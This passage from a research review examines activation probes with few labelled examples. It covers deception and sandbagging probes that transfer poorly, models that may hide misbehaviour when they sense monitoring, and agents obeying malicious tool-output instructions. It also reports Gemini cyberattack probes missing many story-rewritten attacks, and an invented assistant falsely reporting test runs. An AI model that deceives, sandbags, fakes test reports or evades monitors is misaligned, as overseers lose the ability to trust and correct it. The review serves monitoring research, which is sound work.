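Extra negatives help partly because they reduce the noise in the difference between the two class averages. If representations have noise of variance σ² in some direction, the difference between the averages of n positives and n negatives has variance 2σ²/n. With unlimited negatives, the variance falls to σ²/n, the same as with 2n examples of each kind. Extra negatives therefore help a mean-difference probe at most as much as doubling both sets would. Fitted probes can gain more, because they also use the negatives to estimate which directions are noisy. For both kinds of probe, the benefit shrinks once there are enough positives.

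Fitted probes also have to correct for the imbalance, because with 3 positives and 1,750 negatives, a probe can reach a low average penalty by rejecting every example. For their linear and autoencoder probes, Tyagi and Heimersheim weighted the examples so that both classes had equal influence, which makes each positive count about 583 times as much as a negative. Their attention probes had lower AUCs with the imbalanced data.

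The gains are averages over the five best designs, and someone with three positive examples wouldn't know which designs those are. The paper shows absolute AUCs only in charts. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and the results on text messages show that the benefit may not carry over to a new source. Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that success on spam doesn't guarantee success on new, complex kinds of misbehaviour.

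### Synthetic positives and larger models

Another way to deal with scarce positive examples is to have a language model write more. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o mini the 1 to 10 real spam emails and asked it for new ones that differed in structure. A program rejected exact duplicates.

For the five best designs, adding one synthetic email per real one worked best. It raised the AUC by 0.026 and the share caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 10.4 percentage points, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Averaged over all 13 designs, two synthetic emails per real one worked best. Bringing the total to 10 or 20 times the number of real emails made the results worse on average, especially when there were very few real ones. The researchers suspect that the probes began to learn GPT-4o mini's style.

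Adding more synthetic emails kept improving autoencoder probes but made prototype readouts much worse. With only one real email, 19 similar synthetic ones can pull the prototype far from it.

The researchers read the synthetic emails and found some that were very similar to each other. This problem could be worse for misbehaviour that only an advanced model can produce, because that model might have to write the additional examples itself, and nobody could easily check whether they were genuine or varied enough.

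Larger models may need fewer positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, and probes on the larger ones usually detected spam better, most clearly with 1 to 10 positives. There were exceptions. On text messages, for example, the model with 1.7 billion parameters sometimes did better than the one with 4 billion. They probed a single layer in each model, so an unlucky choice of layer could explain some of the exceptions.

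### Do autoencoder features help?

A few labels can be enough to pick out a rarely active feature, so autoencoder features should suit few-example learning. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this with Gemma-2-9B on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024.

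For each task, they simulated a user who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Adding autoencoder probes to the user's options did not raise the final test AUC on average, for any number of examples. This held when the share of positives varied between 5% and 95%. In a separate comparison, autoencoder probes coped with wrong labels no better than logistic regression did.

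With very few examples, the validation data can't reliably pick the best method, so this test could miss an advantage on some tasks. But a user with few labels would have the same problem.

Tillman and Mossing (2025) seemed to find the opposite in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. On GPT-4o, probes on autoencoder features often did better than probes on the raw activations, but the feature probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while the ordinary probe used only the last token. With plenty of labels, a harassment probe using just 10 of the autoencoder's roughly 500,000 features was competitive.

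Kantamneni and colleagues show how much such a result depends on pooling. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, the autoencoder probe won on 2.2% of tasks. When it could use the highest value of each feature, it won on 19.6% of a sample of 60 tasks. Its share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use attention pooling.

Both papers found that taking the highest value of each raw activation doesn't work well. As with FCM, this is because a single axis of the residual stream usually doesn't represent anything.

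Features with clear descriptions can also be narrower than they seem. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it wasn't active for the French phrase at all, which five English examples would not have shown.

### Asking the model first

Researchers can also give a language model the concept in words. Tillman and Mossing added a question to the end of each text, such as whether it contained violence, and told the model to answer yes or no. They then fitted a linear probe to the activations at the last token before the answer. The question presumably leads the model to gather the relevant information at that token, so the probe doesn't have to find it among hundreds of earlier ones.

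The tests covered four tasks: detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and positive film reviews. Adding the question helped most when there were few labels. With many labels, ordinary probes and autoencoder probes came close to or matched the results of adding the question.

A simpler method is to read the model's own answer to the question, which Tillman and Mossing did by measuring how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no". This needs no labels and was a strong baseline, but probes with enough labels could beat it, most clearly at recognising GPT-4o's own factual errors. Putting up to 32 labelled examples into the prompt didn't help, and on harassment and violence it usually made the answers worse. The researchers put little effort into wording the prompts and didn't let the model reason before answering, so they think their results understate how well this method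 can work.

The main drawback is that the model has to process the text again with the question attached, whereas an ordinary probe uses activations the model has already computed. When a model monitors itself, the question could also signal that it is being monitored, which is a risk if training has encouraged the model to hide misbehaviour. Tillman and Mossing saw no sign of this in GPT-4o.

### Many synthetic examples and a few real ones

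McKenzie and colleagues started with only synthetic examples, about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o in which either a lot or very little was at stake. The texts varied in topic, tone, length and language. They then fitted probes to Llama-3.3-70B's activations on these texts and tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes and conversations in which users asked for harmful help.

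The attention probe's average AUC was 0.916. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model that read the text directly caught 55%. However, the probe needed about a millionth of the computing power of the larger language models it was compared with.

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic texts, then continued training them on real examples from the same source as the test data, half of them high-stakes. As few as 32 real examples clearly improved the probes' performance, and with more, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. They also outperformed probes trained only on the real examples, even when there were 256 of them.

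The AUC is probably somewhat higher than a user would get in practice, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and the researchers removed cases it marked as ambiguous. Human annotators largely agreed with GPT-4o's labels.

Hand-written tests also revealed weaknesses. The probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed its answer when the researchers deleted "emergency". It scored a request for instructions on harassing people lower when the request followed a question about a trip to Barcelona.

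### Transfer to new sources

Detecting deception in new situations is harder. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) fitted a probe to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's honest and deceptive answers in role-playing scenarios. They tested it on three other datasets, two involving a model that may lie about insider trading and one involving sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly at a task.

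The probe had an AUC of 0.874 on one of the insider trading datasets, 0.706 on the other and only 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes fitted to labelled examples from the three datasets scored 0.87 to 0.95. So this layer contained the information needed to detect sandbagging, but the direction the probe learned from the role-playing examples was of little use for detecting it.

Yoo and Skapars then looked for directions that would transfer better. They described the role-playing activations by their 100 principal components, the directions along which these activations varied most. They used labels from the new datasets to search for the components that helped most there, but fitted the probe's weights only to role-playing examples. With 8 to 15 components, the AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider trading dataset and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging.

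This search requires labels from the new situation. To choose components without such labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each one, based on the role-playing texts where its value was highest and lowest, and judge whether it was likely to transfer. A probe on the 19 best-rated components reached 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging. Picking the 19 components with the most variation did much worse.

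These results come from one layer of one fairly small model and one training dataset. They suggest that the choice of directions can matter more than the number of labels. They also fit the earlier concern that different kinds of deception may not share one encoding, although the success of the label-guided search shows that some directions carry over from one kind to another.

More labels don't solve the problem if they come from too few sources. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, used 6,049 essays by language learners, from nine collections in seven languages. They trained probes to predict each writer's proficiency level from the activations of seven models, and measured agreement with the official levels on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Large errors counted more than small ones.

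Average agreement was 0.587 when the test essays came from the same collections as the training essays. It fell to 0.379 when the test essays came from a collection left out of training. This was only 0.043 better than a simple model that used just the lengths of the essay, its sentences and its words. Larger models and nonlinear probes did not prevent the drop.

Part of the fall probably comes from the test itself. The collections assign levels in different ways, from crowdsourced comparisons to the course a student was taking, and some contain few beginners or advanced learners. The simple model's score also fell, from about 0.45 to 0.34. But the probes' scores fell about twice as much, so the probes must have relied on things specific to each collection, such as its language or essay topics.

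Probes sometimes transfer well. McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on deliberately varied texts, and it did well on most of the six outside datasets. In Tillman and Mossing's tests, probes that used a question transferred fairly well from English to other languages. Varied training data may partly explain this, but these studies also differ in concept and model, so they can't show how much it contributes.

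### What deployment required

Google DeepMind faced several of these problems at once when it developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work, which informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. The team fitted its probes to 3,175 examples, nearly 2,000 of them attacks. That is far more than a handful, but almost all the examples were short, while real inputs to Gemini can contain up to a million tokens.

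The table compares some of the designs. The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which false alarms on ordinary inputs count ten times as much as missed attacks.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
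| Sum of the highest token scores along 20 directions | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
| Attention within a rolling window of 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the input | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The linear probe failed on long inputs because, as in the earlier example, a short harmful request hardly changes the mean. A request of 100 tokens makes up only about 0.01% of a 900,000-token input. Using the highest scores instead led to false alarms, because among so many harmless tokens, some were likely to score high by chance. The rolling window avoided both problems without any long training examples. Training on long inputs worked slightly better but required 22 times the resources.

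The design of the probe mattered less when the test data resembled the training data. On public datasets where it did, the best design had an AUC only about 0.03 higher than logistic regression. The improvement for Gemini therefore came mainly from handling the change in text length between training and testing.

Choosing a cut-off also took considerable data. Kramár and colleagues set it on separate validation data, with different penalties for missing an attack, flagging an ordinary request and flagging a legitimate security question. They also used this data to pick the best of 100 versions of each design, trained from different starting weights. Neither choice would be reliable with only a handful of positive examples.

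Kramár and colleagues used their probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in these measurements is large. A few-example probe could do the same job if its mistakes only led to some extra computing.

Deliberate evasion remained a serious weakness. When another model rewrote attack requests as part of a story, the rolling-window probe missed 42% of them, and Flash missed 21%. The probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed gradually over several messages. Its training data had thousands of labels but only 41 examples of these gradual attacks, so detecting them was still a few-example problem.

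## How can a readout be checked when labels are scarce?

Checking a readout usually takes more labels than fitting it. Clay and colleagues built each FCM definition from five images and tested it on 500. Someone with only ten verified cases of deception has to decide how many to use for fitting and what they can conclude from testing on the rest.

### How much can a small test prove?

If a readout detects all ten of ten held-out positives, we can conclude with 95% one-sided confidence only that its detection rate is at least 74%. A readout with a true rate of 74% would detect all ten about 5% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

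*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the general formula for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. Applied to a readout that makes no errors on n independent cases, the formula gives an upper limit on the error rate of 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The table also shows how much a single error changes the limit.

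| Test examples | Upper limit with no errors | Upper limit with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 29 | 10% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.6% |

A readout can miss a positive or raise a false alarm on a negative. Showing that the false alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 negatives with no false alarms, or 473 with one.

The error bar that most papers report is misleading here because it is proportional to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of test examples, so it shrinks to zero when every answer is right. In simulations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that even with 100 test questions, nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and consider the exact method used in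 the table too cautious. For ten right answers out of ten, the lower limit is about 79% with the Wilson interval and 76% with the Bayesian one, so the choice of method matters much less than the number of examples.

All these limits assume independent examples, and ten frames of the same door are not independent. A similar problem arises when a monitor checks a task at several points. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that with a 5% false alarm rate per check, ten independent checks give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless task.

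### Why are negatives usually cheaper?

If a concept is rare, almost every random input is a negative. When one input in 1,000 contains the concept, 299 random inputs contain 0.3 positives on average. If the readout detects one of these unlabelled positives, it counts as a false alarm and makes the readout look worse than it is. Checking the few highest-scoring inputs by hand will usually catch such mistakes.

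Using more random inputs also makes the fitted direction more stable. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) show that the variance of a concept vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They note that random images are practically unlimited, while a typical concept in one widely used image collection has only about 50 examples. But they kept the concept examples fixed, so their result does not account for variation caused by the choice of those examples.

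Negatives alone can also set the threshold. If the user places it at the highest score among m independent negatives, the false alarm rate stays below α with confidence 1 − δ as long as

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The table uses this calculation, so a 5% limit requires 59 negatives and a 10% limit requires 29. One of Gao's tests, on an agent that operates a website, had only 23 independent negatives. A threshold that gives false alarms on 10% of negatives would have a 9% chance of producing none among 23, above the 5% allowed, so Gao's procedure set no threshold.

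A threshold can fail even when there are enough negatives to set it. Gao also tested probes meant to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One had an AUC of 0.92 but, at the threshold for 5% false alarms, detected none of the 38 positive cases. Another had a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10%, but the rate on the test cases was 18.7%. A rate that high would have a probability of about 0.2% if the test cases came from the same distribution as the calibration cases. A user therefore needs some positives to check that they score above the threshold, and fresh negatives whenever the source of inputs changes.

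### The hidden label costs

Someone who fits a probe to five examples may have used hundreds more to choose its settings. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, studied this problem in prompts with five worked examples. Earlier researchers had often used large validation sets to choose the wording. When Perez and colleagues chose it using only the five examples, they closed 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For most models, the chosen prompt beat a random one only about 56% of the time. Five examples are no better for choosing a probe's layer or design.

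Choosing the *layer* by its test score distorts that score more than any other choice. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and a probe on any of them detects 80% of positives. With ten test positives, each probe has an 11% chance of detecting them all. If the layers' errors were independent, at least one probe would get a perfect score 97% of the time. Real layers make similar errors, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *PRISM* (2026) compares probes at every layer of tool-calling language models and warns that even narrow confidence intervals at individual layers are weak evidence of how reliable the selected layer is. Selecting among repeated training runs causes the same problem. Kramár and colleagues kept the best of 100 versions of each probe, and this selection added more uncertainty than the limited size of the test set did.

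A user can avoid this by taking the layer from another concept. Tyagi and Heimersheim did so for spam, using the layer that had worked best for ordinary probes in an earlier study of the same model. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) provides some support for choosing a fairly late layer by default. Across 17 concepts in 29 language models, probes from just beyond the region where a concept's examples were best separated beat probes from the layer where separation peaked in 69% of cases. They did no better than probes from other layers at a similar depth, so the exact layer seems less important than avoiding one that is too early. The user still has to fit a new direction at the chosen layer, since a concept's directions at the start and end of such a region had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285.

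*Regularisation strength*, the size of the penalty on large weights, is easier to carry over. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), varying it changed the AUC of probes for animals' biological traits by only 0.008 on average in the second half of the network. It may matter more with five examples, but a mean-difference probe doesn't have this setting.

The same threshold worked across concepts for FCM in the maze, where evidence always lies between 0 and 1. The scores of a linear probe have no common scale, so a threshold of 2.5 set for "spam" can't be reused for "deception". The user can still reuse the rule for setting the threshold, such as taking the highest score among 299 negatives, which requires only negative examples for the new concept.

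Tyagi and Heimersheim use fixed settings for their main results because their scenario has too few positives to set any aside for validation. They also report results with tuned settings, but their charts don't count the positives used for tuning, so reproducing those results takes more labels than the charts show.

### The coverage study

How many examples a probe needs depends on whether learning one kind of case helps with the others. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) studied three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty fitted probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT using 10 to 590 of these conversations, half positive and half negative, then tested the probes on 14 other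 sets, each covering a different kind of case, such as medical notes or unjustified refusals.

The study summarises each learning curve by its *half-gain size*, the number of examples needed for half the eventual improvement. The median was 22 for the high-stakes and harm probes, but 164 for the instruction probes. In a wider comparison of 383 curves from four models, the concept and the kind of case explained 42–45% of the variation in the logarithm of half-gain size. The probed model, the model that wrote the examples and the level of detail in its prompt together explained less than 10%.

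To find out why instruction probes need so much more data, Checkervarty trained probes for each kind of case on examples of that kind only, on all kinds, and on all the other kinds. The table gives medians for synthetic examples, with medians for real examples in brackets.

| | High-stakes | Harm | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, own kind only | 7 (12) | 7 (9) | 11 (17) |
| Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | 8 (16) | 18 (20) | 117 (75) |
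| Share of the improvement without the own kind | 95% (95%) | 90% (76%) | 67% (51%) |
| AUC on other kinds after training on one | 0.98 (0.87) | 0.86 (0.75) | 0.80 (0.59) |

Each kind is about equally easy to learn by itself. The instruction probes need more data mainly because learning to recognise an unjustified refusal hardly helps to recognise a reply that contradicts a document. On a logarithmic scale, this lack of transfer accounts for 79% of the gap in data needed between instruction and the other concepts with synthetic examples, and 66% with real ones.

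Checkervarty proposes a rule for estimating how many times as many examples a mixed set needs as a single kind:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

Here K is the number of kinds, and T is the AUC on other kinds after training on one. For instruction with real examples, R = 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1, and the measured median was 4.7. The rule's estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 kinds with real examples, but only for 8 of 13 with synthetic ones. Synthetic examples also make transfer look easier than it is. For instruction, they give an estimate of 3.0, but the measured value was 6.3.

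A half-gain size of 7 to 17 examples corresponds to about four to nine positives, so five positives may give roughly half of the possible improvement on one kind of case. If transfer between kinds is high, the user can choose whichever kind is easiest to verify. If it's low, five positives spread over six kinds are too few for any of them. With five positives and five negatives drawn from all the real examples, the average AUC was 0.73 for high-stakes, 0.61 for harm and only 0.58 for instruction. A user in this position would do better to narrow the concept, for example to unjustified refusals, and fit a separate readout for each further kind as labels become available. Clay and colleagues advise choosing examples that differ from each other, which is sensible within a kind, but kinds that share no pattern would then compete for FCM's few places.

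Three concepts are too few to show how often transfer is low. The study also relied on real labels even when training on synthetic examples, because Checkervarty decided when to stop each run by checking the probe's performance on a separate set of 290 to 1,908 real labelled examples. When the training examples were real, Checkervarty used a synthetic set for this check.

### Telling four problems apart

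A readout may perform poorly because it needs more labels or because the network does not encode the concept, and it may perform well only because it relies on a confound. The following tests help to distinguish these cases.

| Problem | Symptom | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few labels | Results vary widely between draws of examples | Redraw the examples, then add more: the spread shrinks and the average rises | More positives, especially of missing kinds, and more random negatives |
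| Concept not encoded | Every draw does badly, and more labels hardly help | A richer readout with many labels also fails, at several layers | A different network or further training |
| Encoded, but not uniquely | Stable results, but the readout confuses the concept with something similar or misses a whole kind | Near-miss negatives still cause errors after refitting, but a richer readout separates them | The richer readout, or a separate definition for each kind |
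| Confound | Good results on the original source and poor ones on a new source | Refitting with examples that break the link fixes the errors | Keep those examples, and test on another new source |

The first check is to redraw the split between fitting and test examples, because this needs no new labels. Ten positive examples can be split in 252 ways into five for fitting and five for testing. The results aren't independent, because the splits share examples, but they show how much the readout's performance depends on which examples were used to fit it.

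If the results are consistently poor, the user needs a richer readout, such as one that multiplies pairs of activations or uses the covariance. This takes many labels, so synthetic positives may have to make up for the missing ones. A failure is more convincing if the same procedure succeeds on a comparison concept that the network is known to encode. A success counts only if it is measured on held-out data, and a control task can help rule out memorisation.

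Near-miss negatives are inputs that resemble the concept but lack it. The user can find some with few labels by running the readout on unlabelled inputs and labelling only those with the highest scores. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected their horse-free "horse" images in a similar way. Inputs chosen by score are not a random sample, so the user can't estimate the false alarm rate from them.

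A readout can fail on near-miss negatives because its training examples were confounded or because the network has no pattern unique to the concept. Refitting with more examples can distinguish the two. Suppose a door readout responds to lamps. If adding doors without lamps and lamps without doors corrects it, the network had a usable pattern for doors and the original examples were confounded. If the readout still can't separate doors from windows after refitting with many labelled windows, the pattern it uses isn't unique to doors. If a richer readout can't separate them either, the network may not represent the difference.

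*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) applied this kind of test to probes that supposedly detect whether a language model recognises that it is being evaluated. It varied the format of the prompts independently of their context and found that the probes mostly responded to benchmark-like formatting. Probes became insensitive to format only when format and context were not linked in the training examples.

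If the AUC remains high on a new source but the false alarm rate changes, the readout may only need a new threshold.

### An invented case

Suppose engineers want to detect when a coding assistant falsely reports that it ran the tests. They have 12 verified cases, all from Python projects, and as many ordinary replies as they need. They use a mean-difference probe and reuse the layer from an earlier probe for another concept, so they only have to choose the threshold.

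The probe is fitted to six of the twelve cases and 1,000 ordinary replies, then tested on the other six cases and new replies. Over 50 random splits, the AUC averages 0.95 and rarely falls below 0.90. When the probe is fitted to three cases instead of six, the AUC averages 0.93. More labels of the same type would therefore add little, and the network clearly encodes something that these cases have in common.

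Next, the engineers run the probe on 20,000 unlabelled replies and read the 40 with the highest scores. In 34 of them, the assistant *truthfully* reports that the tests passed. All 12 original cases mention passing tests, while few ordinary replies do, so the probe may have learned to detect that topic. Logs record when the assistant ran the tests, so the engineers can collect 500 truthful reports without labelling them by hand. The probe's AUC for separating false reports from truthful ones is only 0.56.

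The engineers refit the probe with half of the truthful reports as negatives, and the AUC on held-out reports rises to 0.90. The same simple readout works with different negatives, so the problem was a confound in the original choice of negatives. If the AUC had stayed at 0.56, they would have tried a richer readout with synthetic false reports, and then other layers.

Finally, they collect ten new false reports and 299 truthful ones from Java projects. The old threshold flags 12 of the truthful reports, or 4%, so they raise it to the highest score among the 299. Five of the ten false reports score above the new threshold, which supports a detection rate of at least 22%. The probe can send some false reports to a human reviewer, but a report it doesn't flag may still be false.
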